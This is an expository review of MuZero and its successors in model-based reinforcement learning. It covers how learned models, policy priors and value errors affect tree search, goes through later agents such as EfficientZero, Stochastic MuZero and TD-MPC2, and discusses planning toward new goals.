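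The policy prior determines where MuZero's search looks, so removing it shows how well the other learned parts support planning on their own. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which ignores the prior, tries every action at one depth before going deeper, and picks the action with the highest value found.

Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations try each of them once. Choosing the action with the highest value was substantially worse than following the policy network without any search, even with the exact simulator. With the simulator, the value network was the only learned part still in use, so its errors must have caused the failure. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that these errors are larger for actions the policy rarely takes. Choosing the maximum increases the effect of these errors because it favors the action the network overrates most.

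He and colleagues tested the model more directly with what they call free search. They gave every action the same prior probability and replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model. The rollouts could last up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. For comparison, they ran the same search with the true model.

In Cart Pole, free search with the learned model worked to some extent but was much worse than with the true model, and in Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely. This was a harsh test, since the rollouts could run more than six times as long as the unrolls in training, and MuZero's value network normally makes such long rollouts unnecessary. The result shows that these models cannot replace a simulator, but they may still be useful for short searches with a good value network.

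Restoring the policy prior but keeping the random rollouts made the learned model more useful. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a search with enough simulations then beat the policy network alone, though by much less than a search with the true model did. In Breakout, more simulations helped, but the search never beat the policy network. Ordinary MuZero, which uses its value network, beat its own policy network in Breakout by a wide margin, so the value network probably accounts for much of the benefit of search in that game.

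He et al. speculate that the learned model helps mainly by giving the agent a more powerful way to compute values and policies, and less by simulating what would happen. This fits their results on three tasks but is harder to reconcile with Go, where MuZero searched about as well with its learned model as with the exact rules, even in searches far longer than those it had trained on.

### The prior as a restraint

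With a true model, a policy prior mainly saves time, because a long enough search will find the good actions without it. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, He et al. found that the prior mattered more with the learned model than with a true one, and that its advantage did not quickly disappear as they added simulations. They suspected that the prior kept the search on actions whose outcomes the learned model could predict.

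To check, they measured the model's errors along the paths the search explored in Cart Pole, using agents after 2,000 training steps. With the policy prior, the paths stayed closer to the policy and the errors were smaller than with equal priors for all actions. The policy network learns from the agent's own searches, so the actions it favors are the ones that appear most often in the model's training data.

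Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, describe this restraint mathematically. Let q(a) be the value the search currently gives action a, P(a) its prior probability and N the number of simulations. They show that the share of visits each action receives approaches the probabilities y that maximize

Σₐ q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

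The sum is larger when the search chooses actions with high values. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far y has moved from the prior, and |A| is the number of actions. Each simulation visits the action for which one more visit would increase this objective fastest. Regularized policy optimization methods limit how far a policy can change in one update, and they include several successful model-free algorithms.

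The solution is

y(a) = λP(a) / (α − q(a))

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the corridor, suppose the prior is 0.6 for west and 0.4 for east, and the search has the correct values, 0.45 and 0.729 after rescaling. With c = 1.25, the formula gives east a probability of 57% after 5 simulations, 73% after 50 and 91% after 800. The weight λ falls from 0.40 to 0.17 and then to 0.04, because it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. A longer search therefore relies more on its values and less on the prior.

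This is desirable when the values are right, but suppose the corridor also has a side door that leads nowhere, and the model would wrongly rate it above everything else. The prior gives 99% to east and 1% to the door. Until the search tries the door, this rating has no effect, and the door's score is only its bonus, while east scores about 0.73 plus a small bonus. Under MuZero's selection rule, without random noise at the root, the door's bonus catches up only after nearly 3,000 simulations, so a 50-simulation search would never encounter the error. After that first try, almost every simulation goes through the door, and it becomes the most visited action after about 6,000 simulations in total.

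The same restraint delays good discoveries. If the door really were the best exit, the search would overlook it for just as long.

### Do the errors average out?

Guei and colleagues varied the number of simulations per search in five games, using agents trained with 16 in board games and 18 in Atari games. In Go and Gomoku, more simulations led to better play. In Pong, they made no difference because the agent could already achieve the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance declined once the search reached thousands of simulations.

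They explain the successes by the canceling of errors when the search averages many predicted values. If the true value of action i is μᵢ and the t-th prediction is wrong by δᵢ,ₜ, the mean after n predictions is

X̄ᵢ = μᵢ + (δᵢ,₁ + … + δᵢ,ₙ) / n

The search will settle on the best action as long as the average error goes to zero, even if individual predictions get worse as the search goes deeper.

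The proviso is essential, as the corridor example shows. Going east is worth 1.458 and going west 0.9. Suppose the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.8. In one case, the errors average zero for both actions. In the other, the model also overrates west by 0.6 on average, so the mean for west approaches 1.5. The table gives the probability that east has the higher mean.

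| Predictions averaged per action | Errors average zero | West overrated by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 49% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 36% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.01% |

Averaging removes the random part of the error but leaves the shared part. When the shared part is large enough to reverse the order of the actions, a short search may still choose correctly by luck, but a long one will almost always choose wrongly. If the model overrated both exits by 0.6, their order would stay the same and the error would do no harm. The shared error matters only if the model overrates some actions more than others, which is likely when the data cover some actions much better than others.

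Guei and colleagues' measurements only partly support their explanation. Averaging greatly reduced the errors in Go but barely reduced them in Pong, though Pong is easy enough that the remaining errors did not lower the score. They did not run the averaging test on Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man, the two games in which longer searches hurt performance. Shared errors are a plausible cause of that decline, but nobody has measured them in those searches.

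## Do later agents learn models that support better planning?

Later agents changed how the model learns, how the search uses it, or both. Most of them score higher than MuZero when experience is limited, but a higher score does not prove better planning. The agent in *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's Atari results without deep search. It learns a model as an extra training task and acts directly from its policy network. Learning to predict what follows an action can therefore improve an agent that barely plans, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that change the search or inspect the model.

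### A stronger training signal

In each of its 26 games, the Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent 100,000 decisions, which is 400,000 frames or about two hours of play. MuZero's median human-normalized score on this benchmark is 22.7%. EfficientZero, a modified MuZero that Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, reached 109.0%. The model-free agent DQN needed 500 times as much data to reach a median of 96%.

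Ye and colleagues argue that MuZero's loss gives the dynamics function too little to learn from. The reward is a single number and often zero, the value target contains the network's own errors, and the policy target comes from a search inside the same imperfect model. They added a consistency loss, which compares the predicted latent state ŝ with the latent state s that the representation function computes from the real next observation:

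L = −cos(P₁(s), P₂(P₁(ŝ)))

P₁ and P₂ are small networks, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Training treats P₁(s) as a fixed target, so the prediction moves toward the encoding. EfficientZero applies this loss at each of the five unrolled steps. When the corridor robot steps from cell 2 to cell 3, the reward of 0 carries little information about the robot's position, but the encoding of cell 3 gives the model hundreds of numbers to match.

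De Vries and colleagues had tried a similar term on two simple control tasks, with mixed results. Ye and colleagues found it critical in most environments with image observations and little data. The term makes the model consistent with its own encoder, but not necessarily accurate. If the encoder leaves out the ball in Breakout, a prediction without the ball still matches the encoder's output.

EfficientZero also changes how the model predicts rewards. In Pong, it is easy to predict that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to predict the exact step at which the point will be lost. This difficulty caused the large reward errors that Guei and colleagues measured in Pong. The search needs only the discounted sum of the rewards along a branch, which Ye and colleagues call the value prefix. EfficientZero predicts this sum directly, using a recurrent network that takes the predicted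 latent states in order, so it does not have to predict the timing of each reward correctly.

EfficientZero also combines the rewards recorded in old data with a value estimate from its current model, to limit how much outdated behavior influences the value targets.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from planning. SPR, a model-free agent, trains with a similar consistency loss but never searches, and its median score on the same benchmark is 41.5%. EfficientZero's higher score suggests that searching with the predictions helps more than learning from them alone, but the two agents differ in many other ways.

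### Learning from a few simulations

Gumbel MuZero keeps MuZero's model and changes the search. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) shows that a short search can make an agent worse even if it correctly evaluates every action it tries. Suppose three actions have values of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling an action with these probabilities gives an average value of 0.2. A search with two simulations that tries the two most probable actions and chooses between them gives 0, because it never tries the third.

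Their solution is to sample the actions to search. They add a random number g(a), drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each action's probability and search the n actions with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing n different actions according to the policy. The agent then chooses the sampled action with the highest

g(a) + log π(a) + σ(q(a))

where q(a) is the value from the search and σ is any increasing function. Without the last term, this choice would be an ordinary draw from the policy. The last term can change the choice only to an action with a higher value, so on average the search can't do worse than the policy. In the example, two draws include the third action 49% of the time. If σ gives values enough weight, the agent then always picks it and earns 0.49 on average.

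When there are enough simulations to visit each action several times, the search eliminates candidates in rounds. With 200 simulations, for example, it starts with 16 actions, divides the simulations equally among four rounds, and drops the worse half of the remaining actions after each round.

The guarantee holds only if the action values are correct. Suppose the model rated the third action at −1 and σ gave values a large weight. The agent would then always choose another action it had sampled and earn 0, less than the policy network earns alone. Danihelka and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in the Atari game Beam Rider, where some information is hidden from the agent. Scores fell when they gave the search's values so much weight that the policy prior hardly mattered.

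The new search greatly reduced the number of simulations needed for learning. On 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. Both used 800 simulations in the final test, so the result does not show that two are enough to play well. With 400 simulations on full-size Go, Gumbel MuZero was at least as good as MuZero. The method therefore makes better use of a short search, but it does not address errors in the model.

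### EfficientZero V2

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combined the consistency loss with a Gumbel search and extended both to continuous actions. At the root, the search samples some actions from the current policy and others from a flattened version of it, which makes unusual actions more likely. Deeper in the tree, it samples fewer actions at a time, all from the policy, so that the simulations reach further ahead.

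EfficientZero V2 also uses search to compute value targets. It averages the value estimates from all N simulations of a new search instead of relying on rewards that an outdated policy collected. Wang and colleagues bound the squared error of this average by a quantity that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. Such a bound can hold only if the errors of different simulations are largely independent, since averaging does not remove an error that they share. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that model errors can make these targets inaccurate, and they use ordinary multi-step returns early in training and for recent data.

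They also varied the number of simulations. On difficult control tasks such as making a four-legged robot walk, 32 simulations worked better than 16 or 8. Even with 8, the search beat an earlier continuous-action version of MuZero's search that used 50. This is evidence that better search helps, but the agents also trained with these searches, so it doesn't isolate the value of planning at test time.

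Wang and colleagues list the following results on Atari 100k.

| Agent | Searches before acting | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | yes | 22.7% | 56.2% |
| SPR | no | 41.5% | 70.4% |
| DreamerV3 | no | 49.0% | 112.0% |
| BBF | no | 91.7% | 224.7% |
| EfficientZero | yes | 109.0% | 194.5% |
| EfficientZero V2 | yes | 128.6% | 242.8% |

EfficientZero V2 scores highest, but the mean score of BBF, a model-free agent, is close behind and exceeds that of the original EfficientZero. The means also depend heavily on a few games. Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix account for more than half of EfficientZero V2's mean, and it scored below the human reference in 11 of the 26 games, including a score of 0 in Freeway.

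Newer agents are not necessarily stronger on this benchmark. *NASDAQ* (2026) adds learned dynamics to Q-learning and scores 17 in Breakout and 1,320 in Asterix, while the older EfficientZero V2 scores 400 and 61,810. EfficientZero V2 scores higher in seven of the ten games compared. Comparisons between papers are rough, so the published scores don't settle which agent of 2026 is the strongest. For example, Wang and colleagues list a Breakout score of 31 for DreamerV3, while *NASDAQ* lists 10.

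### Chance outcomes as branches

None of these changes fixes the problem that MuZero's model predicts a single next state. Suppose a robot can take a sure reward of 3 or open a box that is equally likely to contain a prize of 10 or a fine of 10. After looking inside, the robot can accept the contents or refuse them and get 0. The best plan is to open the box and accept only a prize, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average.

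A deterministic model has only one latent state for the opened box. If the robot accepted at random in the training data, accepting and refusing both earned 0 on average. A search that looks past the opening therefore values the box at 0 and takes the sure 3. If the robot accepted only prizes, the data contain no fines, and the model learns that accepting always earns 10. The search would then turn down a sure 7 to open a box worth 5.

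Stochastic MuZero, introduced in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022), separates the agent's choice from the chance event. The model first predicts an afterstate, which is the situation after the action but before the chance event. In the example, the robot has opened the box but not yet seen its contents. At this point the search tree has a chance node with one branch for each possible outcome. The search samples a branch according to the predicted probabilities and reaches an ordinary decision node. The robot can now accept in one branch and refuse in the other, so the search finds the correct value of 5.

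Nobody has to label the outcomes, because an encoder network assigns each chance event one of a fixed set of codes during training, based on the later observations (Schrittwieser 2022, in a blog post with the same title). Another part of the network learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate. The search uses these predictions because the later observations are not available to it. In *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, Ozair, Li and colleagues had already built a search over both actions and discrete codes for the environment's response.

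The evidence for better planning is more direct for Stochastic MuZero than for EfficientZero. In Go, where nothing is random, its model learned to predict a single outcome, and it played as well as MuZero. In backgammon, the model learned 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, though this does not guarantee that it learned the right probabilities. Stochastic MuZero clearly beat MuZero at the puzzle game 2048, as well as earlier programs that had the exact simulator. In backgammon, it played better with more simulations, and with a far smaller search it outperformed the strongest setting tested of GNUbg, a program that examines several million positions per move.

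### Memory and objects

MuZero's dynamics function carries all the information for later predictions in a single latent state. Suppose a lamp in cell 2 shows which exit leads to the reward, and the robot can see the lamp only from that cell. As the search looks ahead to cells 3, 4 and 5, the function must copy the information about the exit into each new latent state.

UniZero replaces the dynamics function with a transformer, a network that can refer back to earlier items in a sequence. According to *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026), the sequence alternates between states and actions. The transformer outputs a policy and a value after processing each state, and a reward and the next state after processing each action. In the corridor, it could refer back directly to the lamp when predicting what happens in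 cell 5, as long as cell 2 is still within the limited history it processes.

Vakhitov and colleagues built COMET on UniZero's design and divided each state into parts called slots, ideally one per object and one for the background. An encoder learns to find the slots in images collected by a random policy and then stays fixed. The transformer receives the action combined with each slot separately, because predicting every object from a single action vector worked poorly. COMET trains its predicted slots to match those from the fixed encoder, again using a kind of consistency loss. The policy and value networks learn to weight each slot by its relevance to the decision.

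One study compared COMET with UniZero and several object-based agents on eight tasks. The agents had 500,000 steps on six of the tasks, one million on a shooting game, and two million on a task of pushing objects to a goal. COMET had the highest average score early in training. It did best in two tasks that involve comparing objects, roughly matched the others in the shooting and pushing games, and was no better at lifting a block with a robot arm. In the robot tasks, the encoder sometimes merged the block with the background, and further training could not correct this because the encoder was fixed.

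COMET differs from UniZero in its encoder, its dynamics, and its policy and value networks. Its advantage could therefore come from recognizing the relevant object sooner rather than from better planning. Running both agents with and without search would help distinguish these explanations.

### Dreamer and reconstruction

Dreamer's model learns to reproduce what the agent observes. Oh describes the general structure of such models. Let m be a memory, z a latent state, a an action and x an observation:

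- memory: m_t = H(m_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})
- latent state from a real observation: z_t ~ q(z | m_t, x_t)
- predicted latent state: ẑ_t ~ p(z | m_t)
- reconstructed observation: x̂_t ~ p(x | m_t, z_t)

The symbol ~ means the model draws a sample. During training, the model learns to reconstruct real observations and to predict the latent states they produce. To imagine a rollout, it starts from a real observation, then repeatedly lets the policy choose an action, updates the memory, and samples the next latent state. Because it samples, an imagined box contains either a prize or a fine, never an average of the two, so the policy can learn to look first.

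Dreamer trains its policy on rollouts imagined by its world model, then acts from the policy without searching. Its scores therefore measure how well the policy learns from imagined experience, and they depend on the model's accuracy under that policy. DreamerV3 imagines 15 steps ahead. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is long enough for model errors to accumulate too much, but their comparison of complete agents does not isolate the effect of rollout length.

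A model that reconstructs images learns from every step, even those without a reward, and keeps details that may matter later. But it also uses capacity on the changing colors of the corridor walls, and small objects contribute little to its loss even when they are important. MuZero's model is trained on value prediction instead, so it can ignore the walls, but it learns little where rewards are rare. The consistency loss is a compromise that provides a training signal at every step without requiring the model to reconstruct images.

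On control tasks with camera images and 100,000 to 200,000 interactions, EfficientZero V2 averaged 726 points out of 1,000 and DreamerV3 averaged 499. Wang and colleagues note that EfficientZero V2's advantage over other agents shrinks with more data. Since the two agents also differ in search and value learning, we can't tell from these scores which kind of model is better.

### TD-MPC2 and the value at the end of a plan

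TD-MPC2 plans over continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints. It uses a consistency loss and has no decoder, so its model resembles EfficientZero's. Its planner is a relative of CEM and plans again after every action. The score of a sequence with H steps is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴV̂(z_H)

where V̂ is a learned value of the final latent state. As in MuZero's search, this value stands in for everything beyond the rollout. On control tasks with 50,000 to 100,000 interactions and direct readings of the robot's state, Wang and colleagues report an average of 741 for TD-MPC2, 723 for EfficientZero V2 and 517 for DreamerV3. TD-MPC2 predicted 9,216 latent states for each decision, while EfficientZero V2 predicted 32.

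*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) finds that TD-MPC2's planner clearly outperforms its policy network on difficult movement tasks, which is good evidence that the model supports planning. But this gap also creates a problem, because V̂ estimates how well the policy network would do from the end of the rollout onward, although the planner will still be choosing the actions then. The planner therefore evaluates its options using value estimates for a weaker agent.

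In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the value estimates, V̂, with the average return of 100 episodes in which the policy network acted alone. They found that V̂ was also far too high, even as an estimate of the policy network's return.

| Task | Numbers per action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid sliding | 61 | 746% |
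| Humanoid running | 61 | 2,159% |

They trace this to a mismatch between the planner and the policy network. The planner collects all the data, but the value targets are computed as if the policy network will choose the next action. If the network favors an action that the planner never takes, the data contain no evidence of what that action leads to, and an inflated value can persist. An agent that took the action it valued most would try the overrated action and discover the mistake, but a planner that finds a better option within its rollout avoids it. The error then remains until the agent starts in a state where it matters.

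TD-MPC2 can overrate what its own policy would do, but *Dream-MPC* (2026) shows that it can also underrate better actions. In a dog-running task, TD-MPC2's value network underestimated the value of a stronger agent's actions. The error was much larger when TD-MPC2 had trained without its planner, probably because it had seen few good actions.

Lin and colleagues prove that looking H steps ahead multiplies the effect of value errors by at most γᴴ⁻¹, compared with choosing greedily. They use this to explain why TD-MPC2 still does well on some tasks despite overestimating values. But with γ = 0.99 and three steps, the guaranteed reduction is only 2%. A more likely explanation is that the overestimation raises the estimated values of all the candidate plans about equally.

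To reduce the mismatch, they changed the policy network's training objective to keep the network's actions close to those the planner had taken. They left the planner and the model's loss unchanged. After two million steps, the average score on 13 humanoid tasks was more than twice TD-MPC2's, though the improvement on seven easier tasks was small. In a further test on two tasks, a policy network trained only to imitate the planner's recorded actions, with no objective to maximize value, did nearly as well.

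## Can a MuZero-style agent plan toward a goal it was not trained on?

Researchers usually test MuZero and its successors on the reward used in training. A new goal is hard for such an agent because the old goal has shaped every part of its network. How much of the network remains useful depends on how the new goal differs from the old one.

### Where MuZero keeps its goal

MuZero has no separate description of its goal that an engineer could edit. The reward output predicts the rewards used in training, the value output predicts their long-term total, and the policy prior steers the search toward actions that earned them in training. In board games, MuZero doesn't use a reward output, so only the value output and the policy prior reflect the goal.

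Suppose the corridor's owner moves the reward of 2 from the east exit to the west exit, and an engineer corrects only the reward output. The robot is in cell 3 and follows the best path it can find by looking two steps ahead. Two steps east is cell 5, with an old value of 2, and two steps west is cell 1, with an old value of 1.31. With γ = 0.9, the east path scores 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 and the west path scores 0.81 × 1.31 = 1.06, so the robot goes east. Near the east exit it finds that leaving gives no reward and turns back, but the old values then send it east again. It would wander between cells 3 and 5 forever. A three-step search from cell 3 would find the west exit, provided the policy prior allowed the search to look there.

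The latent state may also lack details that the new goal requires, because MuZero's model can leave out whatever doesn't help it predict rewards, values and policies for the old goal.

### The blue key

Suppose a room contains a red key and a blue key, randomly placed one on the left and one on the right. In training, either key opens the door and earns a reward of 1. Color never affects a reward, a value or the best action, so the representation function h can give both arrangements the same latent state. The model can still be value equivalent, meaning that it gives the right values for the training reward.

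Now the owner wants only the blue key. An engineer keeps the latent states and retrains the reward output on new data, in which the blue key earns 1 and the red key earns 0. The blue key is on the left half the time, and the latent state is the same either way. The best prediction is therefore a reward of ½ for each side. Search can do no better than a random choice, while an agent that could distinguish the colors would earn 1 every time.

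The representation function has to learn to encode the color, and the dynamics function has to learn to preserve it from step to step. Retraining the value output and the policy prior alone wouldn't help, since both use the same latent state.

MuZero's loss allows the model to drop the color but does not force it to. A large network might retain the color by accident, and an additional loss such as image reconstruction would make that more likely. The agent's score on the old task can't show whether the color is still there, but an engineer could check by training a small separate network to predict the color from the latent state.

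The parts that need retraining differ from one change to another:

| Change | Reward output | Value output and policy prior | Latent state and its dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward moves to the other exit | retrain | retrain | keep, if the latent state distinguishes the exits |
| The discount factor changes | keep | retrain | usually keep |
| Only the blue key earns a reward | retrain | retrain | retrain, if the color is missing |
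| A glass partition appears, with the same rewards | usually keep | retrain | retrain |

### New levels and new tasks

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested MuZero on new situations with a familiar goal and on new goals. The new situations came from Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games with randomly generated levels. The agents trained on 500 levels per game for 30 million frames, then played unseen levels. Scores range from 0 to 1.

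| Agent | Mean score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, without a model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with a self-predictive loss | 0.64 |

MuZero did slightly better than the best earlier agents, which had trained on 200 million frames. Most of its advantage over Q-learning came from learning a model, since a Q-learning agent that learned a model but never searched with it scored 0.45. The additional losses helped even more. The contrastive loss trains the model to distinguish the actual next observation from unrelated ones, and the self-predictive loss resembles EfficientZero's consistency loss. The additional losses hardly helped with 10 training levels but made a large difference with 100 or more.

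Anand and colleagues also trained a decoder to read the latent states without influencing them. In the game Chaser, ordinary MuZero's latent state contained the character's precise position only for the current step. When trained with image reconstruction, the model could still predict the position several steps ahead. The character's position matters for the reward, unlike the color of the keys, so MuZero can lose information that is relevant even to the goal it was trained on.

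The tests of new goals used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. When the task stayed the same and only the target changed, both MuZero and Q-learning succeeded almost every time. Both did much worse when the task itself was new. The table shows results for agents that trained on 10 or 45 tasks and then attempted others, first without further training and then after fine-tuning on the new tasks.

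| Test | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| New tasks, no further training | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| New tasks, after fine-tuning | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| 45 training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| New tasks, no further training | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| New tasks, after fine-tuning | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

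The test without further training is harsh because MuZero received only the last 15 frames, which may not be enough to work out what a new task requires. Fine-tuning took 10 million steps, a fifth as many as the original training. Pre-trained agents learned faster than agents that started from scratch, so some of what they had learned transferred. But after pre-training on 45 tasks, fine-tuned MuZero did no better than fine-tuned Q-learning, which has no model.

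Reconstruction made little difference on new tasks without further training and helped only slightly after fine-tuning, which suggests that missing details like the color of the keys were not the main obstacle. Anand and colleagues suggest other obstacles. The training data mostly show behavior useful for the old tasks, so the model may be inaccurate elsewhere. The agent also has to discover what earns a reward in the new task, and a model of the arm's movements doesn't contain that information.

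### Giving the agent its goal as an input

An agent can pursue different goals without retraining if the goal is one of its inputs from the start. The policy becomes π(s, g) and the value V(s, g), where s is the state and g now denotes the goal, not the dynamics function. The corridor robot would receive "reach cell 5" along with its observation, and its search would use the prior and values for that goal. Training on many goals could teach the network to handle similar ones.

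An untrained agent seldom reaches the goal it is given, so it rarely earns a reward. Hindsight experience replay (HER) solves this by changing the goal afterward. Suppose the robot is trying to reach cell 5 and moves from cell 2 to 1, back to 2 and then to 3. The attempt failed, but the same steps are a successful example of reaching cell 3. Training can use them that way because the goal doesn't affect where each step leads.

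*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this relabeling. The trainer must be able to compute the reward for the substituted goal. HER also assumes that each goal is either reached or not, and that every state corresponds to exactly one goal. These assumptions fit "reach cell 3" but not "avoid bumping into people on the way", because the final state doesn't show whether the agent bumped into anyone.

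Tree search raises another problem because its policy targets also depend on the goal. When the robot moved from cell 2 to cell 1, it was searching for a path to cell 5. Getting the right target for cell 3 would require a new search. Moro, Likmeta and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Directed Planning via Hindsight Experience Replay*, avoid this extra search by keeping the original search probabilities as targets. They argue that the policy still improves on the current network because it did reach the substituted goal. But the policy may be inefficient. In this example, the robot would learn that stepping west from cell 2 is a reasonable way to start toward cell 3, which is to the east.

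Moro and colleagues added relabeling to AlphaZero. In one task, the agent had to turn a random string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. Plain AlphaZero solved this almost perfectly with 10 bits and failed with 18, but with four substitute goals per step it solved the task with 70 bits. When steering around a wall, the agent reached the goal in about 10% of episodes without relabeling and in most episodes with it. With relabeling, it also learned to assemble sequences of operations for a quantum computer almost perfectly, although these take about 180 steps on average. It did better than plain AlphaZero in randomly generated mazes too, but still failed in many of them.

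In *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, Vazaios, Brugger and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing the substitute goals. Four substitute goals per step worked best in a bit-flipping task and eight in a maze. With too many, the relabeled data displaced the original experience and training became less stable. They also trained an agent to find equations that fit a table of measurements. An equation that doesn't fit the given table is still correct for the data it would produce, so they relabeled failed equations from the search tree as solutions for that data. This agent needed less search to find a suitable equation than agents trained by reinforcement learning alone or supervised learning alone, although supervised learning took much less time.

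Both groups gave the search an exact, deterministic model, so their results show that tree search can learn to pursue many goals, but not that a learned model would be accurate enough. Relabeling could also improve a learned model. If some recorded attempts carried the goal "hold the blue key" and others "hold the red key", color would affect the reward, and the model would have to represent color to minimize MuZero's loss. This would help only with differences that appear among the training goals.

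*Divide-and-Conquer Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020) searches over sub-goals instead of actions. It requires a policy that can attempt any goal and an estimate of how likely that policy is to succeed. If the policy reaches a distant room directly 30% of the time, but reaches a doorway 80% of the time and the room from there 70% of the time, going via the doorway should succeed about 56% of the time. The search doesn't need a model of individual steps, but the success estimates must be accurate for every sub-goal it considers. Moro and colleagues object that the computation it needs grows with the number of states, which rules out very large problems.

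### A bitrate limit as a goal

In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022), Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues trained MuZero to choose how coarsely to compress each frame of a video. The goal was to maximize picture quality while keeping the average bitrate below a target supplied by the user. Finer compression gives a better picture but uses more bits, which leaves fewer for difficult scenes later in the video.

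MuZero needs a single reward, so the designers had to combine the bitrate limit and video quality. They could subtract a penalty proportional to the excess bitrate from the quality score, but the right penalty depends on the video and the target. When Mandhane and colleagues tried a version of this method, the agent was hard to train, often left most of its bits unused, and exceeded the limit by more than 5% in a quarter of the tests.

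They replaced the penalty with a contest in which MuZero competes against its own past results. For each combination of video and target, the system stores a running average of the quality and of the overshoot, which is the bitrate minus the target. The agent's reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

- If the new attempt or the past average exceeds the limit, the new attempt wins when its overshoot is no greater than the average.
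- If both are within the limit, the new attempt wins when its quality is at least as high as the average.

Suppose the target is 512 kilobits per second and past attempts average 530. A new attempt at 520 wins even if the picture is worse. Once the average falls to 505, an attempt at 515 loses regardless of picture quality, while one at 510 wins if its quality at least matches the past average. The agent therefore learns to meet the limit first and improve the picture afterward.

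Mandhane and colleagues compared the agents with libvpx, a widely used encoder with hand-designed rules, on 3,062 clips at nine target bitrates. One variant of the agent was also rewarded for using fewer bits when it couldn't improve the quality.

| Controller | Above the limit | More than 5% above | Within 5% of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | 64.00% | 6.13% | 71.34% |
| MuZero with a penalty | 25.83% | 25.49% | 0.68% |
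| MuZero with the contest | 20.34% | 2.04% | 84.14% |
| MuZero with the contest and credit for fewer bits | 16.10% | 2.25% | 70.12% |

The agent trained through the contest stayed within the limit much more reliably than libvpx did, but it still exceeded the limit in one test out of five. The reward encourages the agent to stay within the limit but doesn't guarantee that it will. A small excess is acceptable in video streaming, but the method would be a poor way to enforce a limit that must never be broken.

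The bitrate saving also depended on how quality was measured. The reward used PSNR, a score based on the squared difference between the original and compressed pixels. At the same PSNR, the variant rewarded for using fewer bits needed 6.28% less bitrate than libvpx. At the same VMAF, a measure designed to match how people perceive quality, it needed only 1.88% less.

The network took the target bitrate as an input, and four of the nine test targets had not appeared in training. Each of those four lay halfway between two training targets, so the results support generalization to similar goals. A different kind of goal, such as using as few bits as possible for a given quality, would require a new reward and new training.

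This success is better evidence about MuZero's training than about planning during use. The agents searched during training, with 200 simulations per decision, but in the tests they chose each action directly from the policy network to save time. Mandhane and colleagues report that training the model to predict quality and bitrate as well as value was also crucial. Predicting wins and losses alone did not teach it enough about how compression works.

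### Why many goals require a model

The video controller handled a narrow range of goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can handle a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, even if its designers gave it no explicit model.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent sees the full state, the rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach cell 4, then return to cell 2", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer who sees only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

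√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a corridor has no exits and a slippery floor, so that a step east from cell 3 succeeds 80% of the time. The agent must try this step ten times, returning to cell 3 after each try. For a given number r, it chooses whether to aim for at most r successes or more than r. An ideal agent picks the more likely outcome. For r = 7 it aims for more than seven successes, which has a probability of 68%, and for r = 8 it aims for at most eight, which has a probability of 62%. This switch shows that the step succeeds about 80% of the time, and more tries allow a finer estimate.

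With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.19 for goals of up to 11 sub-goals and 0.06 for goals of up to 101. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the bound at 101 sub-goals is 0.015, larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent by this standard and still fail to model rare accidents.

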